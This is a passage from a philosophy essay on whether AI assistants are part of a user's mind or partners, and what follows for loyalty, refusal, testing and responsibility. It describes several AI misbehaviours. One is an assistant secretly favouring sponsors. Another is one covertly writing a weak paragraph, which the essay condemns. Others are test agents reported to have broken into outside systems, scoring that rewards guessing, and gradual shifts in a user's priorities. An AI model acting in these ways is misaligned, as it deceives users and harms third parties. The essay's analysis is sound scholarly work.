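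A disloyal assistant can behave exactly like a loyal one. At a weight of 0.9, the assistant recommends Hotel A, just as it would if the sponsor counted for nothing. Suppose it goes on like this for years and never meets a choice close enough for the sponsor's interests to change its recommendation. If an assistant must be loyal to be part of Mara's mind, the boundary of her mind depends on a number in a company's software that has never affected anything she did. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because of what it does for him, so the assistant differs from a forged banknote, to which one could compare it. The banknote is still a forgery even if every shop accepts it, because whether a banknote is genuine depends on where it came from.

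The alternative response is that the assistant can be part of Mara's mind and still harm her. The philosopher Jan Slaby uses the phrase "mind invasion" for something similar. As Timms and Spurrett summarise him, some environments, especially workplaces, shape people's behaviour and habits through their feelings, in ways that damage their interests. Suppose everyone in Mara's office answers email at midnight, and after a year she feels guilty when her phone is off. The guilt is her own feeling, even though it benefits her employer.

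Addiction supports this response up to a point. Spurrett's *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies* begins with the cigarette, which its makers refined in ways that made taking in nicotine more harmful. A smoker's craving owes much to other people's designs, earns them money and may kill her, but it is still part of her mind. So we can't exclude something from a mind just because it serves somebody else and harms the owner. But nobody thinks the cigarette is part of her mind too, so the comparison doesn't show that an outside product can be.

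Indoctrination, unlike addiction, shows the difference between holding a belief that someone else instilled and being disposed to accept whatever that person says next. Imagine a man who grew up in a sect and believes he owes its leader a tenth of his wages. The leader taught him this and lives on the proceeds, but the belief is the man's own, and he would keep it if he moved abroad. In a second sect, the members call the leader every morning to learn the day's doctrine and believe whatever he tells them. They don't yet believe tomorrow's doctrine, even if they are certain to accept it, because the leader hasn't decided what it will be.

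Both leaders profit, so loyalty can't explain the difference, which lies in who holds the content between uses. Otto's rewritable notebook falls between the two sects, because the address is on the page before he looks but stays there only as long as the company doesn't change it. A hotel recommendation is more like the morning call, because it doesn't exist until Mara asks for it.

Disqualifying every system that an outsider continues to control also seems too strict. Suppose Inga has an implant that repairs a failing memory, and her clinic can adjust it by radio. As long as the clinic only maintains the implant, the memories it helps her retrieve are hers. If the clinic started selling advertisers changes to the implant, she would say it was tampering with her memory, and that complaint would hardly make sense unless the memory was still hers.

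I expect Mara's complaints would differ in the same way between her uses of the assistant. If in (a) it began to favour notes that mentioned a bus company with an advertising contract, she could fairly say that someone had interfered with her remembering. If the report in (c) favoured the same company, she would feel as if a researcher had been taking the company's money. The sponsor's influence would be equally wrong in both cases. It doesn't determine which use involves a part of her mind, because (c) was already outside her mind when the assistant had no sponsor.

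### Ownership and loyalty

The proposed remedies make different assumptions about whether the assistant is part of the user's mind. In *The ethics of extension*, Stronge (2026) assumes that our devices are part of our minds, and asks what it means to pay a company monthly rent for access to a part of oneself, or to find advertisements in it. He concludes that private companies shouldn't own technologies that serve core functions such as memory. He wants public funding, cooperative ownership and open standards instead, perhaps with a public AI agency comparable to a health service. He also takes up the philosopher Seth Lazar's proposal for assistants that run on people's own machines and manage their dealings with the large platforms.

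Stronge accepts that if devices only influence a mind from outside, as the ordinary view holds, it is an open question how troubling the companies' power is. His case therefore depends heavily on the extended mind thesis. But that thesis also makes one of his remedies, public ownership, more worrying. If a company shouldn't own part of Mara's memory, it isn't obvious that a government should, and Mara has a particular reason to object because she is a policy analyst who writes about that government's bus fares. Stronge wants protection from both political and commercial interference, and a system on her own computer could offer that more convincingly than a public agency could.

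If Mara ran the system herself, the developer could no longer change it overnight, and she would decide when to update it. But somebody else would still have trained the model, and a preference for certain hotels could be in its weights from the start.

A duty of loyalty fits an adviser better than it fits a part of the user's mind. The law already imposes such duties on people who look after others' affairs. A solicitor, for example, may not secretly take money from the other side. Since an assistant can't owe Mara anything, the duty would have to fall on the developer. It would forbid a weight below 1 unless she had agreed to it, whether or not anyone thought the assistant was part of her mind. But a duty of loyalty presupposes two parties, one of whom acts for the other. If the assistant really is part of her memory, "disloyalty" is too mild a word for selling its contents, and the law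 on assault might be a closer model than the law on agents. Chalmers says, in a passage that Stronge quotes, that if a phone is part of its owner, stealing it is more like assault than theft.

Labels presuppose an outside source even more clearly, since they work by reminding Mara that somebody else is speaking so that she can discount what she reads. They protect her reasonably well against an ad beside an answer. They protect her less in (b), where she accepts phrases faster than she could consider who might have paid for them, and not at all against a sponsor's influence on an unlabelled ranking.

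Outside testing doesn't depend on either view. An auditor could ask for the same recommendation many times, changing only what a sponsor stood to gain, and see whether it changed. The result could depend on the test cases. With the two hotels above and a weight of 0.9, the sponsor's gain from Hotel B would have to rise from 5 to more than 10 before the assistant recommended it, so an auditor who stopped at 9 would find nothing wrong. If B were worth 7.8 to the user, the recommendation would change as soon as the sponsor's gain passed 2.8. Auditors should therefore look for bias in close decisions, where Mara would be least likely to suspect it.

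## What changes for AI alignment if the AI is a part rather than a partner?

Like a sponsor, people who have never used Mara's assistant can have a stake in what it does, because her briefings affect them. Suppose she wants to take the subsidy from one rural route and spend it on a fare cap. A man named Hale runs that route with six buses. Her notes contain a rumour that he inflated his passenger numbers. They also show that an audit cleared him. She asks the assistant to find the rumour, write a paragraph that makes readers doubt his figures without saying anything false, and leave out the audit. If the paragraph works, Hale may lose his business.

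Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims it should. People dispute whose aims those are, and the answer may depend on whether the assistant is part of Mara's mind or a partner. That distinction may also affect whether the assistant is allowed to refuse her, whether testers should examine the model alone or Mara and the model together, and who answers to Hale for the result.

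### Machines that extend a person

The idea of thinking with a computer is older than the extended mind thesis. For *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) tracked his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for example by looking things up and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this work while people set goals, proposed hypotheses and judged results.

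Licklider's proposal is closer to the partner view, even though it sounds like an extension of the person. He contrasted it with "mechanically extended man", in which the machine only extends the person's arm or eye. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, two organisms that can't live without each other. He did expect the contributions of person and computer to blend so completely in some tasks that it would be hard to separate them. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) is closer to the extension view, because it studies a person and her tools, concepts and methods as a single system.

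Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, apply the extension view to alignment. They say most work on AI safety treats the system as a separate agent that people must constrain. But AI now helps determine what people notice and which options they consider, often before they start to deliberate, as the proponents of System 0 argue. It therefore changes the person who is supposed to supervise it. Gutoreva and colleagues conclude that constraining the AI from outside can't achieve alignment, which requires designing the person and the AI as one system in which each regulates the other.

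In this system, people keep responsibility for goals and value judgements, while the AI finds patterns and draws inferences on a scale that people can't match. The paper has no single list of design principles, but it recommends that a system should:

- show where its claims come from, when it can
- say how uncertain they are
- let users compare different sources
- prompt users to check when the stakes are high
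- let users see what it is focusing on

An assistant built this way would probably show Mara the audit next to the rumour, but so would a careful adviser. A developer could adopt all five principles while holding that the assistant is outside her mind, and the first and third even assume that she is dealing with outside sources. The conclusion that external constraint can't work is also too strong. Gutoreva and colleagues cite decades of research on people who rely too much on automated advice, and that research treats the machine as a separate aid. Their framing does add a reason to judge an assistant by how it affects its user's thinking as well as by what it writes.

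*Cyborgism*, a 2023 post addressed to alignment researchers, goes further and proposes that only the human's preferences steer the joint system. It recommends base models, which have only been pretrained and have no stable preferences about where a text should go. The user works with a program called Loom, which displays the model's alternative continuations as branches of a tree. She prunes the branches she doesn't want and continues from the others.

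By this standard, Mara's assistant doesn't extend her in the right way, because its training has given it preferences that she can't see. One nudge from these preferences matters little, but *Cyborgism* points out that many nudges in the same direction can steer a whole line of thought. Alignment then means keeping aims out of the machine rather than giving it good ones. This is hard to keep up, according to the post, because a tool often becomes more useful when it takes over some of the steering. A missile that corrects its own course, for example, hits its target more often but is also slightly more of an agent.

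Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, argues that language models are elements of human agency even though they have no purposes of their own. He compares them to buildings and public institutions, which affect what people can do without intending anything. He also takes seriously the critics who say that digital products bring their makers' interests into their users' thinking. If those critics are right, an assistant could be an element of Mara's agency without serving her.

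### What developers ask of a partner

Developers' published rules for their models mostly describe the AI as a separate party with its own duties. Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls Claude an "AI collaborator", though it warns that the word can suggest more shared ownership than Claude usually has. Under the constitution, Claude should give weight to instructions from three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. OpenAI's chain of command is similar. Under either document, Mara's assistant answers to others as well as to her.

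Hale isn't one of the assistant's principals, but under Anthropic's constitution Claude still has some duties to people like him. If Claude negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should instead keep the benefit of humanity in mind when interpreting its rules, but not act directly for humanity's benefit unless someone asks it to. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants an assistant that advocates for Hale on its own initiative.

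The constitution allows Claude to decline a task as a conscientious objector. Claude should be open about declining, though it needn't always explain why, and it shouldn't deliberately do poor work while pretending to do its best. For now, it should practically rule out reporting a user to outsiders without authorisation. Claude could therefore refuse to write Mara's paragraph, but it shouldn't email Hale to warn him.

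The constitution also treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that someone else causes with Claude's help. Its analogy is that a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who taught a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Mara's request falls between the two. She decides whether to send the briefing, but the assistant would write the misleading words, knowing what they are for.

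These documents are the clearest statement of the partner framing in practice because they specify what an assistant should do when its user and someone else want different things.

### The rumour and the audit

In their simplest forms, the two framings answer the four questions about Mara's request like this:

| | The assistant is part of Mara's mind | The assistant is her partner |
|---|---|---|
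| Whose aims should it serve? | Mara's | Mara's, within limits that protect other people |
| May it refuse her? | No | Yes, if it does so openly |
| What should testers examine? | Mara and the model together | The model |
| Who answers to Hale? | Mara | Mara for the briefing, the developer for how the assistant behaves |

The first answer in the middle column doesn't mean the assistant should do whatever Mara says. Parts of a mind can interfere with a person's latest plan. If she tried to write the paragraph unaided, she might keep remembering the audit, and her memory would be working properly. She probably also has other aims, such as being fair and keeping her reputation, which the paragraph would damage. An assistant that served all her aims would bring up the audit even though she had asked it not to.

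The framings differ more if Mara has thought about the audit and doesn't care. If the AI is part of her mind, Hale's protection depends entirely on her conscience, because nothing in an extended mind has to object to what its owner has firmly decided. A partner with duties of its own could still object, so Hale would have some protection besides Mara's conscience.

It is harder to say whether the assistant may refuse a request. According to *Cyborgism*, the model has no preferences that could lead it to refuse. Gutoreva and colleagues want the person and the AI to constrain each other, which leaves room for refusal, but they don't say when the AI's constraint should prevail. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* gives companies the strongest reason to be careful about building in refusals. It argues that when someone regularly reasons with a system, limiting the system may intervene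 in her thinking and so infringe her cognitive liberty, the right to control her own mental processes. At present, the company that imposes a limit also decides whether the limit needs to be justified.

The paper is mainly about companies that discourage long or emotionally close conversations. One of its examples is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many of them said they had lost something that mattered to them, and commentators treated this as a sign of unhealthy dependence. The paper responds that a company can err by allowing an attachment that harms a user, but also by taking away something that was helping her think. Companies and regulators consider the first kind of harm and mostly ignore the second.

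Those limits protect users from themselves. A refusal in Mara's case would be much easier to justify because it would protect Hale. People accept defamation laws, which restrict what a person may publish even if she composed every word in her head. Cognitive liberty gives Mara a strong claim to think what she likes about Hale, but not to damage him with the help of an unwilling company.

The argument does have some force against refusing to show Mara the rumour she asked the assistant to find. The rumour is in her own notes, so if use (a) extends her mind, an assistant that hid it would be interfering with her memory. The paragraph she asked for doesn't exist yet, so declining to write it takes nothing from her that she already had. The assistant could therefore return both pages, the rumour and the audit, and openly decline to write the paragraph. That would respect her access to her own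 notes and Hale's interest in a fair briefing. A defender of the extension view might still say that a private draft is closer to a thought than to an act, so the assistant should write it and let Mara decide whether to publish it. But Mara has said what the draft is for, and she could send it with one keystroke.

It would be wrong for an AI assistant to deliberately write a weak paragraph for a user and hide that from her, whether the assistant is her partner or part of her mind. A partner that did this would be deceiving her. If the assistant were part of her mind, its developer would have made her worse at writing without telling her.

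### Testing the model or the pair

A tester who examines only the model can send it Mara's request a thousand times with small changes and count how often it refuses. This test is easy to run and repeat, but it doesn't measure whether people like Hale are protected. A model that always refuses to write the paragraph would pass, even if Mara then wrote it herself from the page the model found and Hale was no better off. Suppose another model writes the paragraph but adds a sentence about the audit, and half its users then change their minds. That model would fail, although it protected more people like Hale.

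Noller therefore wants evaluations to cover how a model fits into people's lives as well as how it scores in isolation. He also cites work by Kalai and colleagues on how scoring can encourage models to guess. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns none. Developers who train for such a test improve the assistant's score but make it less trustworthy.

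Gutoreva and colleagues suggest two measures for the pair. One is the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's over many interactions, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other. Suppose Mara and the assistant each judge a long series of proposals, and each approves half of them. If they agree on a proportion *p*, the mutual information in bits is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

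If they agree half the time, it is 0, because knowing the assistant's verdict doesn't help us predict Mara's. If they agree 80% of the time, it is about 0.28, and if they always agree, it is 1.

Gutoreva and colleagues offer this only as a sign of how closely the two are connected, and it doesn't show more than that. Mara scores 1 whether she always copies the assistant or always does the opposite. The measure is also symmetrical, so it can't distinguish an assistant that flatters her by repeating her views from one whose views she adopts. She and the assistant might also agree because both have looked at the same good evidence. Their other measure is how far a person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This is closer to measuring influence, particularly if researchers choose the suggestions at random, as Shaw and Nave did with their chatbot's answers.

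They also discuss a framework that distinguishes relying on AI too often or too rarely from relying on it in the wrong cases. Suppose the assistant would do better than Mara on 60 decisions out of 100, and she would do better on the other 40. She follows it on 60 decisions, which is the right number, but she picks them at random. On average, she will follow it on 24 decisions where her own judgement was better and trust herself on 24 where the assistant's was better, so she will choose the worse source 48 times. Tests of the model alone can't reveal this, because the model performs equally well whichever decisions she picks.

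Testing people and models together is slow and expensive, though, and the results depend on the people. A model that is safe with a cautious policy analyst may be dangerous with someone who wants to ruin a competitor. A company also cannot let volunteers hurt somebody to find out whether a model would help them do it. So whether someone thinks the assistant is part of Mara's mind or her partner, they have reason to test the model alone for help with serious harm and also to test what the two produce together.

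Both kinds of test may miss some of the risks. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, suggests that people could instead become parts of the AI, as nodes in a worldwide network of AI services. She worries that products from different companies could combine into systems that nobody designed and that escape the usual alignment methods. Exchanging signals with a network doesn't by itself make Mara part of it, but the worry about combined products doesn't depend on her being part of it. If Hale's bank used an assistant that read Mara's briefing and lowered his credit rating, both products might still have passed every test their makers had set.

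### Somebody for Hale to complain to

The extension view seems to make responsibility simple. If the assistant was part of Mara's mind when it wrote the paragraph, then she wrote the paragraph, and Hale should complain to her. An advantage of this view is that she can't blame the software.

It works less well if the omission wasn't her idea. Suppose she had asked for a fair summary of her notes on Hale, and an update had made the assistant drop whatever looked like a minor qualification, including the audit. We partly excuse people for honest lapses of memory, but less so when they could easily have checked and someone else's livelihood was at stake. Mara should have looked, and she owes Hale a correction. But the developer caused the lapse, and perhaps similar ones in thousands of other briefings, and only the developer can stop it from happening again. If we say only that Mara forgot, we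 overlook the developer's share of the responsibility.

Noller avoids that mistake by holding that responsibility concerns the person and the AI together and can't lie solely with the user or the designer. This fairly describes how the harm came about. But Hale can't get an apology or compensation from a pattern of interaction. If everyone involved can blame the whole interaction, he may be worse off than if the law had arbitrarily held one of them responsible.

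The partner framing carries a similar risk, because people naturally share blame with a partner. An assistant has no money or standing to lose, so no one bears the share of blame that Mara assigns to it. Dividing the responsibility between her and the developer works under both framings. She is responsible for what she asked for, what she could have checked and what she sent, and the developer is responsible for tendencies that she did not choose and could not reasonably have noticed.

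### When nobody is using the agent

Regulating the person and the AI together works only if the person is present while the AI acts. In use (c), Mara is absent for an hour, and some agents run for much longer or take their instructions from other programs. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. Those agents had no user whose thinking they could have been extending. To say what they did wrong, we need rules for how a system should behave towards strangers when nobody is watching, and the partner framing is meant to supply them.

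Gutoreva and colleagues argue that agents working through long tasks disrupt human supervision in a way that better design can't repair, and that supervision should therefore be replaced with mutual regulation. Yet they acknowledge in the paper's limitations that their claims may not apply to agents that work over long periods. The limitation is more convincing than the argument, because if Mara can't supervise an agent she has no contact with, she can't regulate it from within a shared thought process either.

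Defenders of the extension view could reply that they never meant to cover such agents. That reply is reasonable for someone who recommends a way of working, as *Cyborgism* does, but not for anyone who claims that alignment in general has to come from the joint system. Defenders could also count the engineers who launched the agent as part of the joint system. But those engineers didn't choose the agent's individual steps and may have learned of them days later, so including them would stretch the idea of a shared mind to cover every employer and employee.

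Rules for a partner may not be enough for agents either. They guide an agent only if training has made it follow them, and the incidents are a reason not to assume it has. Restricting a system's access and keeping the power to shut it down don't depend on that training. People have usually thought of such measures as controls on an external system, which is the approach Gutoreva and colleagues want to replace.

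### Aligned as a part, misaligned as a partner

The same system can meet the standard for a part of the user and fail the standard for a partner. Suppose Mara writes the paragraph about Hale with a base model in Loom. The model has no preferences about him or about buses. She generates 20 continuations, prunes the ones that mention the audit, and keeps the one that sounds most damning. Her purpose governs every choice, so the model is well aligned as an extension of her. It fails badly as a partner because it helps her ruin a man without objecting.

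The opposite case develops more slowly. Suppose Mara's assistant is honest, follows her instructions, and refuses to mislead anyone. When she starts using it, she cares more about whether isolated people can get to a hospital than about the cost of each trip. Its summaries are accurate, but they usually start with costs because costs are easier to compare. Each briefing shifts her priorities slightly toward cost.

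An invented calculation shows how this could go unnoticed. Say that she gives access for isolated people a weight of 0.7 and cost a weight of 0.3, while the assistant's summaries suggest a weight of 0.4 for access. If each briefing moves her 2% of the remaining distance towards 0.4, her weight after *n* briefings is

0.4 + 0.3 × 0.98ⁿ

The first briefing changes the weight she gives to access by only 0.006, and later ones change it by even less. After 55 briefings it has fallen just below 0.5, so she now cares more about cost than about access. At every stage, the assistant did what she wanted at the time, so it was aligned by the usual standard for a partner. But the person and assistant together have stopped pursuing what she set out to pursue, and no argument persuaded her to change.

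This is the best case for the view that Gutoreva and colleagues defend. Testing single conversations would not reveal the shift, and Mara might not notice it either, because at each point she would approve of what she currently wanted. But the calculation depends on a steady pull in one direction, and real influences may cancel out or fade. Nobody has shown that assistants change policy analysts' priorities in this way.

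Defenders of the partner framing can reply that a partner need not serve only momentary wishes. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should care about users' long-term wellbeing, and that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. A good human adviser would also mention that her client's priorities seemed to have changed. But Mara would be reflecting after her priorities had shifted. If she considers in December whether her reliance has been good for her, she will judge it by priorities that the assistant helped to form.

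Thinking of an assistant as a partner may also make people less careful with it than they should be, as the "AI employee" label seems to have done with some managers. But this risk comes more from the label than from the duties a partner would have. A developer can train an assistant to decline harmful requests and be honest with strangers without encouraging anyone to call it a colleague.

Treating the assistant as part of Mara's mind wouldn't by itself protect her from the gradual shift, because people are often slow to notice changes in their own thinking. It might even make her less suspicious of the shift. But some changes would be justified. If she learned from 55 briefings that expensive routes carry almost nobody to hospital, she would be right to care more about cost. To tell which changes are justified, she could write down her priorities before she starts using the assistant and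 compare them with her current ones every few months. Where they differ, she can look for the evidence that changed her mind. If she finds only a year of summaries that began with costs, she has good reason to return to her original priorities and think again.
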